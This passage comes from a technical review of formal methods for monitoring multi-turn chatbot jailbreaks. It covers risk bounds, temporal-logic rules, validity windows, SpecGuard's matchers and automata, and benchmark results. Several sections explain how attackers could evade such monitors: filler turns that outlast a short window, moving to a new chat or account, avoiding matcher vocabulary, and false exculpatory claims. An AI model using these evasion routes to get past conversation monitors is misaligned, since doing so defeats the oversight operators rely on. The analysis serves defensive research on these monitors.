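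In a test of conversations from one to nine turns long, the bounds generally rose with length for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude but changed little for gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large. The test used a single scenario, so it gives only a rough idea of how risk grows with length.

The February 2026 revision adds Amazon's Nova Premier and ranks it with Claude Sonnet 4 as the safest. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* attributes Nova's low risk largely to built-in guardrails that often block potentially unsafe content, so the result applies to the model and its filters together. Amazon employs three of the paper's six authors, although the article credits the tests to researchers at the University of Illinois. By October 2026 all six models were more than a year old, and their bounds can't be applied to their successors.

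### What the interval covers

The interval bounds the probability that GPT-4o marks a reply as harmful, which can differ from the probability that the reply is harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. Over five turns, it would flag almost 10% of harmless conversations, or about five in a sample of 50. The Clopper–Pearson interval for five flagged conversations in 50 starts at 3.3%, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would receive a "certified" risk of at least 3.3%. More samples would narrow the interval but would not correct the judge's errors.

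The probability also applies only to the distribution from which the conversations are drawn. Wang and colleagues explain an interval of 40–60% by saying that at least 40% of the possible sequences can trigger a catastrophic output. That holds only if all sequences are equally likely. In the lock example, suppose that only the conversations (B, C, D) and (C, B, A) fail. Under the first graph-path distribution, the probability of failure is 2/3, although only half of the four possible conversations fail.

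An attacker doesn't draw conversations at random. If the average conversation fails at least 45% of the time, some conversation in the set must fail at least that often, so an attacker who knew which one to use would do at least as well as the lower bound. The upper bound doesn't limit his success in the same way. With no repeats, 100 queries can form about nine billion five-turn conversations. If all were equally likely, about 640 million of them could fail even with an upper bound of 7.1%, and an attacker needs only one. Neither bound guarantees anything for queries outside the set.

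These limits matter less when comparing two models under the same conditions, which is the main use Wang and colleagues propose for the bounds. A developer could also test whether a monitor helps by certifying a model with and without it, using the same distribution and judge.

### Two claims to be first

Wang and colleagues call themselves "the first to formally specify the temporal safety of LLM responses" in conversation. A year later, Li and colleagues wrote in the SpecGuard paper that, to their knowledge, no prior work had defined a multi-turn violation as a temporal property "both explicitly stated and machine-checkable". The SpecGuard paper doesn't cite Wang and colleagues.

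The later claim is too broad if read literally. "At least one reply reveals the target" is a temporal property of a conversation, and Wang and colleagues wrote it as a formula that a program checks in every sampled conversation.

Li and colleagues could answer that the formula leaves the difficult part, deciding whether a reply reveals q*, to GPT-4o as the judge. They object to existing defences because the criterion for a violation is contained in trained weights, judge prompts or scoring rules, where nobody can inspect it as a rule. That objection applies equally to GPT-4o's verdict. The verdict also resembles the propositions that they exclude from their own vocabulary for being too much like verdicts.

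For example, a judge that looks for instructions to open a door would flag both the man with the absent neighbour and the hobbyist. That is acceptable for measuring how often a model reveals the steps, but not for a monitor that should stop only the first.

Li and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that no formal set of specifications for multi-turn jailbreaks existed before theirs. The work of Wang and colleagues doesn't contradict this claim, because they specify distributions of conversations and a single event, but no rules that relate what happens in different turns.

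## TemporalGuard's past-time rules and how long an earlier turn should count

TemporalGuard is a closer precedent for SpecGuard than QRLLM is. Cohen and colleagues describe it in *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations*, a paper for a symposium held in late July 2026, according to its proceedings, *AI Verification* (2026), more than two months before the SpecGuard paper. According to *SoK*, the survey of formal methods for fact-checking, TemporalGuard grounds messages into atomic propositions, which is the labelling step, and checks policies written in past-time LTL. Li and colleagues were therefore not the first to publish explicit temporal rules that a program checks over conversations, although they may still have been the first to write a set of them for multi-turn jailbreaks.

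*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes TemporalGuard's rules as constraints on a conversation up to the point of enforcement. *CaMeLoT*'s own method checks an agent's plan before execution by writing the requirements from the user's prompt in temporal logic and verifying that the plan meets them. A conversation monitor has no plan of what the user will type next, so it has to rely on the turns so far, which are what past-time operators describe.

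### Updating a rule without rereading the conversation

Checking a past-time operator takes little compute because its value at turn t depends only on the current turn and one stored value from the previous turn. The two recursions below are standard in runtime verification and aren't specific to TemporalGuard.

Write p(t) for the truth value of p at turn t. The operator "once p" has the value

o(t) = p(t) ∨ o(t − 1), with o(0) = false

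where ∨ means "or". Either p is true now, or it was already true at some earlier turn.

For "p since q", the recursion is

s(t) = q(t) ∨ (p(t) ∧ s(t − 1)), with s(0) = false

If q is true at the current turn, the condition is true. Otherwise, the condition is true only if p is true now and the condition was already true one turn ago.

The recursions for "since" and "once" give different results if the man with the absent neighbour says in turn 3 that she has given him a key, which withdraws his goal. For ¬withdraws S goal, s(2) is true because he states the goal in turn 2. In turn 3, *goal* and ¬withdraws are both false, so s(3) is false, and s stays false in turn 4. "Once goal" stays true because its recursion has no term that could make it false again. If he withdraws one goal and states another in the same message, goal(t) is true and so is s(t), which is the cautious result.

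A rule may contain several past operators, one inside another. The monitor computes the innermost first and stores one bit for each operator. A rule with ten operators needs ten bits, which can take at most 1,024 combinations of values, however long the conversation is.

The recursions also save time. A monitor that reread the whole trace after every turn would read 5,050 positions over a 100-turn conversation, while a monitor using the recursions reads 100. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) also presents a linear-time runtime verifier for conversations.

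Only the checker uses fixed memory, since the labeller may still need the whole transcript. The stored bit records only that a goal occurred at some point, so an operator who wants a witness (the turn and the words that led to the alarm) has to store those as well.

### A window of k turns

A validity window limits how long a stated goal counts. The formula O≤k goal means that the user stated a harmful goal in the current turn or in one of the k turns before it.

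Plain past-time LTL can already express this. For k = 2 the formula is goal ∨ Y goal ∨ YY goal, where Y is "previous", so a window makes rules shorter to write but doesn't add anything that LTL couldn't state. Checking the long formula literally would mean storing the last k values of *goal*. A single counter is enough, because only the most recent occurrence matters:

- a(t) = 0 if *goal* is true at turn t
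- a(t) = a(t − 1) + 1 if *goal* is false and a(t − 1) is a number below k
- a(t) = none in all other cases, including before the first turn

The counter is the number of turns since the user last stated the goal. It resets to 0 when the user restates the goal and disappears after k turns without a restatement. O≤k goal is true whenever the counter exists.

A longer version of the lock conversation shows how much the result can depend on k. The last three columns give the value of steps ∧ O≤k goal at each turn.

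| Turn | What happens | Propositions | Turns since *goal* | k = 3 | k = 4 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks how a door lock works | ∅ | – | false | false | false |
| 2 | He says that he plans to look round his absent neighbour's flat | {goal} | 0 | false | false | false |
| 3 | He asks how to open the door, and the model refuses | {asks} | 1 | false | false | false |
| 4 | He asks about a film | ∅ | 2 | false | false | false |
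| 5 | He asks who won a football match | ∅ | 3 | false | false | false |
| 6 | He asks for the first answer as steps, and the model writes them | {asks, steps} | 4 | false | true | true |
| 20 | He asks how to change a bicycle tyre, and the model explains it step by step | {asks, steps} | 18 | false | false | true |

With k = 3, the limit is one turn too short and the monitor misses the violation in turn 6, which it catches with k = 4. A rule without a limit also raises the alarm in turn 6, but its condition is true again in turn 20, when the user only wants to mend his bicycle tyre. If the model had refused in turn 6 as well, the only alarm in the conversation would have been the false one in turn 20.

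The result for k = 3 also depends on how the labeller treats turn 3. The user doesn't repeat his plan, but "the door" clearly means the neighbour's, so a labeller that reads the history could mark *goal* again. The counter would then restart in turn 3 and reach 3 in turn 6, and the monitor with k = 3 would catch the violation. Whoever writes the policy therefore has to decide whether *goal* means that the user states a harmful goal or that he is still pursuing one. The second definition makes short windows safer, but it gives the labeller more to interpret.

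### Windows for separate goals

The alarm about the bicycle tyre has another remedy, the same as for the soup recipe: the rule can cover only steps that would help with the stated goal. In propositional logic, the labeller has to decide that within a single yes-or-no proposition. First-order temporal logic can name the goal instead:

G ¬∃x (helps(x) ∧ O goal(x))

The reply does not help with any goal the user has stated. Mending a tyre doesn't help anyone enter a flat, so turn 20 passes even without a limit on how far back the rule looks.

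Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled seem to have moved in this direction, since the Runtime Verification 2026 programme lists their paper *Monitoring LLM Conversations with First-Order Temporal Logic*. The earlier paper *Runtime verification* presents monitoring algorithms for both propositional and first-order temporal logic.

The added precision requires more memory, because a first-order monitor needs a separate counter for each goal, and the number of counters grows as the user states new goals. A window limits that number again. If the user can state at most one goal per turn, a monitor with a window of k turns never needs more than k + 1 counters, because it can delete the expired ones. The labeller also has to recognise that "her flat" and "the place next door" are the same x. If it treats them as two goals, the rule misses the connection.

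### The rule as an escalation machine

An operator may want to know that a conversation is getting close to a violation. The same rule can run as a machine with four states:

- *ordinary*: no harmful goal is active
- *objective present*: the user has stated a harmful goal within the window
- *escalating*: he has also asked for operational steps while the goal was active
- *violation*: he has received operational steps while the goal was active

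After each turn, the machine updates the counter as before and then determines its next state. "Active" in the table means the counter is a number.

| State before the turn | Condition after the counter update | State after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Any except *violation* | Goal not active | *ordinary* (this is the expiry transition) |
| Any except *violation* | Goal active, and the reply gives steps | *violation* |
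| *ordinary* or *objective present* | Goal active, the user asks for steps, and the reply gives none | *escalating* |
| *ordinary* or *objective present* | Goal active, no request and no steps | *objective present* |
| *escalating* | Goal active, no steps | *escalating* |
| *violation* | Anything | *violation* |

Resetting the counter does not change the machine's state. If the user restates his goal while the machine is in *escalating*, the machine stays there and the counter returns to 0, so the goal counts for another k turns. With k = 4, a goal stated in turn 2 expires in turn 7, but if the user restates it in turn 4, it expires in turn 9.

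In the lock conversation with k = 4, the machine is in *ordinary* after turn 1, *objective present* after turn 2, *escalating* after turns 3 to 5, and *violation* after turn 6. With k = 3, it follows the same path through turn 5. The goal then expires in turn 6, and the machine returns to *ordinary* in the same turn that the user receives the steps.

Distinguishing *objective present* from *escalating* doesn't affect when the alarm sounds, so an automaton that only raises the alarm can merge the two states. It can also drop the goal once its age reaches k, because the goal won't count in the next turn. That leaves k + 2 states: *ordinary*, *violation*, and one for each age from 0 to k − 1. For k = 1 there are three states, as in SpecGuard's automaton for rules about neighbouring turns.

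The extra state lets the operator act earlier. Once the conversation reaches *escalating* in turn 3, the operator can send every draft reply to a slower and more accurate labeller before the user sees it. Most conversations would never go through the slower labeller. To withhold the steps in turn 6, the machine also has to check the draft rather than the delivered reply.

### What a longer window costs

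Suppose the labeller wrongly marks *goal* once, when a novelist describes her burglar, and each later reply independently has a 10% chance of containing operational steps for something unrelated. The chance of a false alarm within a window of k replies is then 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 34% for k = 4, 65% for k = 10 and 88% for k = 20. Real replies aren't independent, since someone who asks for one recipe often asks for another, but the risk from a single labelling error grows quickly as the window gets longer.

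A short window is easy to evade. An attacker who knows the window covers k turns can state his goal, talk about something unrelated for k turns, and then ask for the steps. If the service refuses visibly, he can find k by trial and error. *SoK* describes a typical failure of runtime verification in which the monitor is right about the trace it receives, but the trace omits what went wrong. A short window builds in this kind of omission because it drops the turn where the attacker stated his goal.

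Current test sets provide little evidence about how long the window should be because their conversations are short. The X-Teaming conversations in the THRD experiment had at most seven turns, so no two turns were more than six apart, and a window of six turns gives the same alarms as an unlimited one. In QRLLM's five-turn conversations, a window of four turns has the same effect. An evaluation with k = 6 on these sets would therefore not test expiry, however good its results.

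To choose k from data, an operator would need long attack conversations and long ordinary ones. In the attacks, they would measure the number of turns between the stated goal and the harmful help. In the ordinary conversations, they would measure how often unrelated steps follow a marked goal within k turns. The first measurement would go out of date as soon as attackers noticed the window and spread their requests further apart.

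A single k for every rule is therefore hard to defend. For a minor harm, a short window may be justified despite what it misses, because it keeps the service usable. For a severe harm, it seems better to keep the goal active for the whole conversation and focus on judging whether the reply would help with it.

### Turns, hours and sessions

A window measured in turns ignores the time between them. If the user mentions his neighbour's flat and returns to the same chat three weeks later, the remark is still only one turn old. A script can also push an earlier turn out of the window in seconds by sending filler messages.

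Filler doesn't shorten a window measured in hours, but the attacker can wait until it expires and come back the next day. The same two hours may contain one question from one user and a hundred from another, so the risk of a false alarm varies far more between conversations than with a window counted in turns. The monitor needs reliable timestamps, but it only has to store the time of the latest stated goal.

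An operator can combine the two limits. If the goal counts until both have passed, the attacker has to send the filler and also wait, but ordinary users face more false alarms because a remark stays active through a long pause or a burst of unrelated questions. If the goal stops counting when either limit passes, false alarms become rarer, but the attacker only has to get past whichever limit is easier.

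There is also a reason to relate the window to the model's context, the text that the model can still use. In turn 6, the user can ask for steps based on the answer in turn 1 because that answer is still in the context. If the monitor drops the user's goal while the model can still use the earlier answers, the user only has to wait for the window to close and then ask for the last piece.

A new conversation normally starts a new trace with every bit set to false and every counter at "none", so a user can avoid detection by stating a harmful goal in one chat and asking for the steps in another. To prevent this, the operator can save the counters with the user's account and load them when the next chat begins. Saving these few numbers is less intrusive than keeping the text, but a record that someone once stated a harmful goal is still sensitive.

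Carrying the counter over into later chats makes errors last longer. What the novelist wrote about her burglar would still count when she later asked about recipes or taxes. Family members who share an account would also share a counter, and an attacker could escape it by using a second account. When a user has two chats open at once, a limit in hours works better than a turn window, which is harder to interpret because the turns have no single natural order.

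The saved counter helps only if the user states a goal somewhere. If he splits a harmful project into innocent parts and never says what they are for, there is no goal to carry over, so the operator has to compare the content of the conversations.

### Ending a fact for a reason other than age

The "since" formula keeps a goal active until the user takes it back, however many turns have passed. An attacker can't get around this rule with filler messages, but can still do so by falsely claiming to have a key.

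A goal could also stop counting once changed circumstances make it irrelevant. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) tests a similar idea on systems that adjust their own settings while they run, such as a network of wireless sensors and a service that distributes jobs among servers. A controller proposes an action, and a language model approves or rejects it. The system keeps changing while the model checks the action, so an approved action may no longer be acceptable when the system carries it out.

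Shraga and colleagues used a fixed rule to check each proposed action in recorded runs from five simulators, once when the controller proposed it and again eight steps later. The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases in SimDex, the job simulator, and in 48.4% in DeltaIoT, the sensor network. A step represents a different length of time in each simulator, which may explain part of the variation.

The effect of a verdict's age also varied. In the self-healing marketplace mRUBiS, the share of verdicts that had changed rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the DeltaIoT simulator, it was already near 48% after one step and hardly rose afterwards, so no age limit longer than one step could have distinguished fresh verdicts from stale ones.

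Their remedy, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, gives each approval its own lifetime:

lifetime = distance to the limit ÷ recent change per step

Suppose the network must keep its packet loss, the share of messages that get lost, at or below 0.10, and the loss is now 0.06, which leaves a distance of 0.04. If the loss has recently changed by 0.008 per step, the approval lasts for five steps, so the shield blocks an action that comes eight steps after the approval. If the loss has changed by only 0.004 per step, the approval lasts for ten steps and the shield allows the action. When the shield blocks an action, the system applies a fallback.

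The formula sets a minimum value for the recent change so that the lifetime doesn't become infinite when the system briefly stops changing. It also sets a maximum lifetime. The recent change is a moving average in which an observation's weight halves after about 6.6 steps.

At a delay of eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially valid approvals had expired by the time of use. Among the approvals that the shield let through, between 0% and 1.8% had expired. A gate can achieve such low figures by blocking nearly everything, so Shraga and colleagues also compared the systems' performance in DeltaIoT. The shield's average reward was −960, the same as that of a system with no freshness check. A fixed age limit, which gives every approval the same validity window, lowered the reward to −1200. They tested only one fixed limit, and a longer one might have reduced the reward less.

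They report this comparison only for DeltaIoT, so the low expiry rates in the other four simulators could partly reflect heavy blocking. The approvals in the experiment came from the fixed rule, and nobody has yet tested the shield on a language model's approvals. In a separate test, four small language models acted as judges in DeltaIoT, and between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later, though some of those actions may have been unacceptable from the start.

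The shield doesn't transfer easily to suspicion in a conversation. An approval that expires too early makes the system use a fallback and lose some performance, but if a stated goal expires too early, the user gets the steps for carrying it out. The shield also relies on changes that nobody controls, and Shraga and colleagues exclude deliberate manipulation from their threat model. In a chat, the user controls how quickly the subject changes. If rapid change shortened the time a stated goal counts, a user could make it expire sooner by asking a couple of questions about football.

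The shield is a better fit for facts that favour the user. A claim to have a key works like an approval, since it permits a reply that the monitor would otherwise block. An operator could let such a claim suspend the alarm for a few turns without deleting the goal. If the user asks for steps ten turns later, the goal would count again unless the user repeats or supports the claim. Incriminating facts would have longer windows than exculpatory ones, so expiry would make the monitor stricter more often than more lenient.

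Shraga and colleagues measure age from when the system observed its surroundings, not from when the verdict arrived. For both kinds of fact, a monitor whose labeller runs a few turns behind the conversation should likewise count from the turn in which the user made the statement.

### Why a rate needs more than past-time LTL

A window can also apply to a number of events. Let r mean that the model refuses a request in the current turn. "The model has refused at least three times so far" is an ordinary past-time formula:

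O(r ∧ Y O(r ∧ Y O r))

Read from the outside in, it requires a refusal, an earlier refusal before that one, and a third before both.

A formula can still express "at least three refusals in the last ten turns", but written out directly, it has to list the 120 ways to choose three turns out of ten. A program would store ten bits, one for each of the last ten turns, and count the refusals. *SoK* mentions this finite encoding as one way to handle a rolling window.

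No finite automaton can check whether more than half of the turns so far ended in a refusal. Suppose one with N states could. Give it N + 1 conversations that consist of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N refusals. There are more conversations than states, so two of them, with i and j refusals and i smaller than j, must lead to the same state. Now add i turns without a refusal to each. Exactly half of the turns in the first conversation are then refusals, but more than half in the second are. The automaton is still in the same state after both, so it gives the same result for both and is wrong about one. Past-time LTL can't express the rule either, because every formula in it translates into a finite automaton.

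The same difficulty arises with a refusal rate over the last hour, unless the service limits how many messages a user can send in that time. The rate also depends on the turns without a refusal, and each turn leaves the window at a different moment. "At least three refusals in the last hour" is easier to check because a monitor only has to store the times of the latest three refusals.

LTL can express less than finite automata, even for properties that don't involve rates. A standard example is the requirement that something be true in every second turn, whatever happens in the others. A small automaton can check this, but no LTL formula can state it. In *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification*, Havelund and Peled start from Wolper's 1983 proof that propositional LTL has limited expressive power. They add rules that give it the power of Büchi automata,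 which are finite automata that read infinite sequences. The extended logic can express "every second turn" but not "more than half so far", which needs a count with no upper limit.

For real rates, *SoK* recommends either metric first-order temporal logic with aggregation or a stream language. The metric first-order logic adds data values and time limits, so it also suits rules about tool calls. Aggregation adds counts, sums and averages. Stream languages such as RTLola and TeSSLa treat the record as a series of numbers and compute new series from it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) says that stream languages complement temporal monitors for obligations about quantities.

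Such a language can calculate the rate of false alarms and check it against a limit, but someone has to supply the data by reviewing alarms, because a conversation's trace doesn't record which alarms were mistaken.

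## SpecGuard's ten temporal rules and their state machines

SpecGuard's ten rules use two temporal operators, "eventually" and "next", and no rule links turns more than one apart. The rules don't need rates or stream languages. Li and colleagues designed SpecGuard to work from the transcript alone, without trained parameters, so a chatbot's operator can add it without access to the model's weights.

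### Fifteen facts and no verdicts

SpecGuard's trace uses fifteen propositions.

| Concerns | Proposition | True when |
|---|---|---|
| History | *harm context* | the active context concerns a harmful objective |
| History | *objective source* | an earlier turn established an objective that the user can refer back to |
| User | *harmful objective* | the message states or pursues a concrete harmful objective |
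| User | *execution request* | the user asks for actionable steps or operating details |
| User | *evasion tactic* | the request uses a persona, an encoding, an inversion or a similar device |
| User | *continuation* | the user asks to continue, complete or reuse earlier content |
| User | *intent increase* | the request becomes more specific, committed or practical |
| User | *objective reference* | the user refers explicitly to an objective from earlier in the conversation |
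| Reply | *substantive content* | the reply has real content |
| Reply | *procedural detail* | the reply gives procedural or other concrete harmful detail |
| Reply | *method specificity* | the reply names a specific method or mechanism |
| Reply | *action enablement* | the reply supplies a workaround or artifact, or confirms that something is feasible |
| Reply | *targeted content* | the reply gives harmful content tailored to a target, claim or group |
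| Reply | *partial assistance* | the reply gives incomplete help that the user could build on |
| Reply | *effective refusal* | the reply withholds the harmful help |

Li and colleagues admitted a proposition only if it met four conditions. The monitor must be able to decide whether the proposition holds from the conversation so far. The proposition must record an observation, not a judgement. It must distinguish between at least two similar conversations that differ in safety. Finally, several rules should be able to share it, and it must keep a link to the text that supports it.

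The ban on judgements has the largest effect on the vocabulary. For a policy that forbids concrete methods in answer to a harmful request, SpecGuard uses the five propositions *harmful objective*, *execution request*, *substantive content*, *procedural detail* and *effective refusal*. A single proposition, *harmful delivery*, could cover the same policy, but it would be a judgement. With five, a reader of the trace can tell whether the answer to a request was a refusal, general safety information or working steps. Someone who disputes an alarm can also point to the proposition that is wrong.

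The software enforces the ban by discarding eleven labels, including *attack state* and *response unsafe*, before it builds the trace. When Li and colleagues added all eleven to 5,000 random traces, no verdict changed.

The separation is less clear in the appendices, which list the raw findings that activate each proposition. One finding, "harmful action details delivered", activates *procedural detail* but is hard to distinguish from the banned *harmful delivery*. Some findings also activate two propositions. For example, a request for a harmful actor's methods counts as both a *harmful objective* and an *execution request*. A rule with four or five conditions can therefore be satisfied by two findings, one about the message and one about the reply. The formula still shows how the findings combine, but the labeller has already made much of the judgement.

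### How 58 matchers label a turn

SpecGuard's labeller is ordinary code with no language model. Its 52 text matchers each apply a fixed test to English or Chinese text. Some look up words in a dictionary, some use regular expressions, and others check for structure, such as numbered lists or code blocks. They cover nine kinds of evidence, including harmful subject matter, procedures, numbers and code, requests, evasion and refusals. Each match produces a record of who wrote the text, what the matcher found and where.

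One match is rarely enough, so the software divides messages into small units and looks for matches that occur together in a window of up to three neighbouring units. A harmful subject plus a sign of a procedure counts as "capability". For "specificity", the window must also contain a quantity, a ratio, a command, a piece of code or a named parameter. In a long user message, the software focuses on the part around the request, so that a quoted article doesn't count as the user's own words.

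Six relation matchers then work on these records without going back to the text:

- One links a request to the earliest evidence of its objective.
- One carries the objective forward while its source remains active.
- One works out what the user means by a phrase that points back to an action.
- One recognises an objective that the user resumes after a continuation.
- One preserves the link to the original source over several steps.
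- One pairs a request with a reply from the same category of harm.

A request that depends on an earlier objective counts only if the history contains an active objective in the same category. This should prevent the false alarm about the bicycle tyre. Other checks exclude negated statements, safety analysis and isolated keywords.

Li and colleagues wrote and tested the matchers using examples from WildChat and two safety datasets, then froze them before the evaluation. The matchers are fast and always label the same conversation the same way.

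SpecGuard's matchers depend on wording, so an attacker who avoids the expected words could leave the trace empty. In the lock conversation, the user says that he plans to "look round" his neighbour's flat, and a dictionary of harmful terms is unlikely to include that phrase. Corll's list of phrases failed against Crescendo-style conversations for the same reason, though SpecGuard's set of matchers is much more elaborate.

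### Two forms of rule

Several rules share a condition on the reply. Call it *detailed help*:

*detailed help* = *substantive content* ∧ (*procedural detail* ∨ *method specificity* ∨ *action enablement* ∨ *targeted content*) ∧ ¬*effective refusal*

It is only an abbreviation, so there are still fifteen propositions. Four rules concern a single turn and have the form F(B), where B is a combination of propositions.

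| Rule | B |
|---|---|
| Procedure | *harmful objective*, *execution request*, *substantive content* and *procedural detail*, without *effective refusal* |
| Context | *harm context*, *substantive content* and *method specificity*, without *effective refusal* |
| Enablement | *harmful objective*, *execution request*, *substantive content*, and either *action enablement* or *targeted content*, without *effective refusal* |
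| Evasion | *harmful objective*, *evasion tactic* and *detailed help* |

The other six have the form F(H ∧ X G), which means H is true at some turn and G is true at the next turn.

| Rule | H, in one turn | G, in the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | *harmful objective* | *continuation* and *detailed help* |
| Escalation | *harmful objective* | *intent increase* and *detailed help* |
| Refusal bypass | *effective refusal* | *continuation* or *objective reference*, with *detailed help* |
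| Partial escalation | *partial assistance* | *continuation* or *intent increase*, with *detailed help* |
| Objective reference | *objective source* | *continuation* or *objective reference*, with *detailed help* |
| Repeated assistance | *harm context* and *detailed help* | *harm context* and *detailed help* |

All ten rules require a substantive reply, so a user's request alone can't set off an alarm. The repeated-assistance rule triggers only on a second helpful reply, so the first has already reached the user unless another rule stopped it.

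The automaton with the states *search* and *alarm* can check any rule of the form F(B). For F(H ∧ X G), the automaton also has to remember whether the previous turn satisfied H, so it has a third state, *pending*:

- From *search*, move to *pending* if the current turn satisfies H; otherwise stay in *search*.
- From *pending*, move to *alarm* if the current turn satisfies G. If it doesn't, stay in *pending* if the turn satisfies H, and return to *search* if it satisfies neither.
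- From *alarm*, stay in *alarm* whatever comes.

The automaton can stay in *pending* because a user may state his objective twice in a row. The second statement then becomes the possible start of a violation.

### The lock conversation under two rules

Assume for the moment that the matchers do recognise the plan to enter the flat. The continuation rule is

F(*harmful objective* ∧ X(*continuation* ∧ *detailed help*))

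Take a shorter version of the lock conversation, without the question about history. The table omits propositions that don't affect the result.

| Turn | What happens | Propositions | State after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks how a door lock works | – | *search* |
| 2 | He says that he plans to look round his absent neighbour's flat | *harmful objective* | *pending* |
| 3 | He asks for the first answer as steps, and the model writes them | *continuation*, *detailed help* | *alarm* |

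In the original conversation, he asks about the history of locks before he asks for the steps. That harmless question resets the continuation rule, but the objective-reference rule can still flag him.

| Turn | What happens | Propositions | Continuation rule | Objective-reference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He asks how a door lock works | – | *search* | *search* |
| 2 | He states his plan | *harmful objective* | *pending* | *search* |
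| 3 | He asks about the history of locks | *objective source* | *search* | *pending* |
| 4 | He asks for the first answer as steps and gets them | *objective source*, *continuation*, *detailed help* | *search* | *alarm* |

The objective-reference rule succeeds because *objective source* carries the plan from turn 2 into turn 3. The labeller has to set this proposition in turn 3, before anyone knows whether the user will return to his plan, so it must mean that a usable objective is on record, much like the "once" formula O goal.

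The context rule could also raise the alarm in turn 4 if *harm context* is still true and the reply names a specific method. The rule does not compare turns, but one of its propositions contains the history.

SpecGuard thus keeps its long-term memory in the labeller, while the formulas cover at most two turns. Li and colleagues say their checks exclude stale objectives, but they don't state after how many turns an objective becomes stale. This validity window could determine whether the monitor catches the man with the absent neighbour, but an auditor who reads only the ten formulas can't find it.

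### Holding back a reply and explaining an alarm

In runtime mode, SpecGuard labels the user's message first. The chatbot then writes a draft reply to a private buffer, where the monitor labels it and tries out the next step on a copy of each automaton. If none reaches *alarm*, the system saves the new states and releases the reply. If any does, the system withholds the draft, and the operator's policy determines whether to block it, replace it or send it to a person for review.

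The saved trace doesn't change when a draft is blocked. In the lock conversation, the objective-reference rule would still be in *pending*, so a second request for the steps would go through the same check. However, because of the buffer, the chatbot can't show its reply word by word as it writes.

The checking is quick. Li and colleagues ran 17,913 turns through the whole process on an Apple M4 processor in 246.8 seconds, or 13.8 milliseconds per turn. Four worker processes shared the load, so a single turn probably took closer to 55 milliseconds from start to finish, which is still short compared with the time a language model needs to write an answer.

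Audit mode replays a finished conversation from the beginning and records the first turn at which each rule matched. It does not use later messages to reinterpret earlier ones.

Every alarm comes with a witness. For the lock conversation, the witness would list the objective-reference rule, turns 3 and 4, the propositions that matched, and the passages they were based on, including the remark in turn 2. It also contains two short codes, one calculated from the rule and one from the trace, which show whether either has changed since the alarm. A verifier repeats the match and rejects the witness if any part differs.

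Li and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that each automaton ends in *alarm* exactly when the trace satisfies its rule. For the two-turn rules, they show that after every turn, the automaton is in *alarm* exactly when some turn has satisfied H and the next has satisfied G. Otherwise, it is in *pending* exactly when the latest turn satisfied H. This is true before the conversation starts, and each transition preserves it. They also prove that runtime and audit mode give the same verdict on the same conversation, and that later turns can't cancel an alarm.

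The software also passed its own tests. Of 5,000 test traces, 995 set off an alarm, and all 1,652 resulting witnesses replayed correctly. The traces were random combinations of propositions, so the test covers the checker but not the labeller.

According to the paper, a separate evaluation covers missing and wrong propositions, but neither the main text nor the appendices give an accuracy figure for any of the fifteen propositions. The benchmark results include labelling errors but don't show which propositions are unreliable. A wrong *harmful objective* label can also produce a correct alarm by accident, with a witness that replays perfectly.

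### Results on 10,075 conversations

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard with the same propositions and rules on the Chinese and English versions of SafeDialBench and on SafeMTData, a set of ActorAttack conversations. The F1 score in the table, which has a maximum of 1, combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

| | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
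|---|---|---|---|
| Positive conversations | 1,981 | 2,005 | 1,680 |
| Negative conversations | 1,621 | 1,634 | 1,154 |
| Recall | 98.4% | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| False-positive rate | 2.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| F1 | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| F1 of the best baseline | 0.759 | 0.652 | 0.717 |

The baselines were four open-weight guard models: ShieldGemma, WildGuard, BingoGuard and GuardReasoner. Each judged every turn separately, and one flagged turn was enough to flag the conversation. Li and colleagues chose this set-up because the four models have stateless interfaces. As a result, only SpecGuard had access to the conversation history, so the comparison can't show whether temporal rules are better than a learned guard that reads the whole conversation, such as Qwen3Guard.

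The guards also kept their original thresholds. On the English set, ShieldGemma caught only 9.5% of the positives and had an F1 of 0.173. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.901, against 0.943 for SpecGuard. Most of the F1 gap between them therefore seems to come from an unsuitable threshold.

Two other AUCs in the comparison don't fit the verdicts reported beside them. On SafeMTData, WildGuard flagged 53.9% of the positives and 2.2% of the negatives. For a randomly chosen positive and negative, there is a 52.7% chance (0.539 × 0.978) that WildGuard flagged the positive and passed the negative. An AUC based on the same scores as the verdicts must therefore be at least 0.527, but the paper reports 0.444. GuardReasoner's AUC of 0.342 has the same problem, since its verdicts imply at least 0.545. These two AUCs must come from different scores than the verdicts, so they are a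 poor measure of how well the guards separate positives from negatives.

### How much the two-turn rules add

To measure the contribution of the two-turn rules, Li and colleagues kept the labels fixed and switched each family of rules off in turn.

| | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, same-turn rules only | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| F1, two-turn rules only | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.859 |
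| F1, all ten rules | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| Extra positives caught by adding the two-turn rules | 25 | 172 | 184 |
| Extra false alarms | 1 | 14 | 5 |

Adding the two-turn rules raises F1 by 0.006 on the Chinese set, 0.043 on the English set and 0.062 on SafeMTData, and raises recall by about 1, 9 and 11 percentage points respectively. These gains are useful and bring few extra false alarms. On the English set, the two-turn rules add about 15 to the roughly 160 that the same-turn rules produce alone.

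In the same figures, SpecGuard with only its same-turn rules already beats the best baseline by 0.16 to 0.25 in F1, so the two-turn rules aren't the main reason for its lead. Most of the lead comes from the vocabulary, the matchers and the baselines' handicaps.

These few points don't measure history's full contribution, because the experiment removes the "next" operator but leaves the memory in the labels. The same-turn rules still use *harm context*, and the labeller uses earlier turns to interpret a request. Measuring the full contribution would require running SpecGuard with a labeller that sees only the current turn, and Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

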